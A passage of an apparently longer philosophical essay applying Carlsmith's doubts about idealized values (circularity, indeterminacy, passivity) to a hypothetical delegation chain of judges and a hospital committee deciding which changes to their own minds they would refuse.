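Perhaps we could correct the judges' standards by asking what they would value if they were wiser and better informed. On one popular view, the answer determines what they should value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) says that this view was roughly his own best guess, but that he came to doubt it could provide an authoritative standard. The delegation chain can look like a way to find out what Beth's ideal self would think, so his doubts apply to it too.

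*On the limits of idealized values* groups the problems under circularity, indeterminacy and "passivity". Different ways of making Beth wiser may produce versions of her who disagree, and there may be nothing about her now that singles out one of them as her ideal self. She could use her present values to choose among the methods, but those are the values she hoped to improve. In the discussion of the essay, Carlsmith guessed that where people end up depends a fair amount on where they start.

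The order in which Beth meets new arguments and experiences could matter in the same way as the order in which Edwin sees the aircraft fly and land. If so, the equation for *d*ₙ is incomplete, because it measures every judge's distance from a single correct course. Two chains could begin with the same Beth, correct their mistakes equally well, and finish far apart with no uncorrected error in either. Averaging their results would give a compromise that perhaps nobody in either chain would accept.

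"Passivity" is the problem of always waiting for a better self to give the answer. Carlsmith concludes that we can't keep trying forever to approximate who we would become in ideal conditions, and that we have to create ourselves, often now. He still thinks we can reasonably defer to versions of ourselves that we reach by small steps, each approved by the one before. But if he had to choose between the favorite world of a vastly enhanced version of himself and a world of happy puppies, he thinks the puppies would be a fairly safe bet, because he can see their appeal himself.

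If he is right, the first members of the hospital's committee can set a limit without knowing what their successors will think. They can decide now which changes to their own minds they would refuse, and ask people without devices to help enforce that decision. Later members may still overturn it, and there may be no fact about whether the earlier or later members were right.
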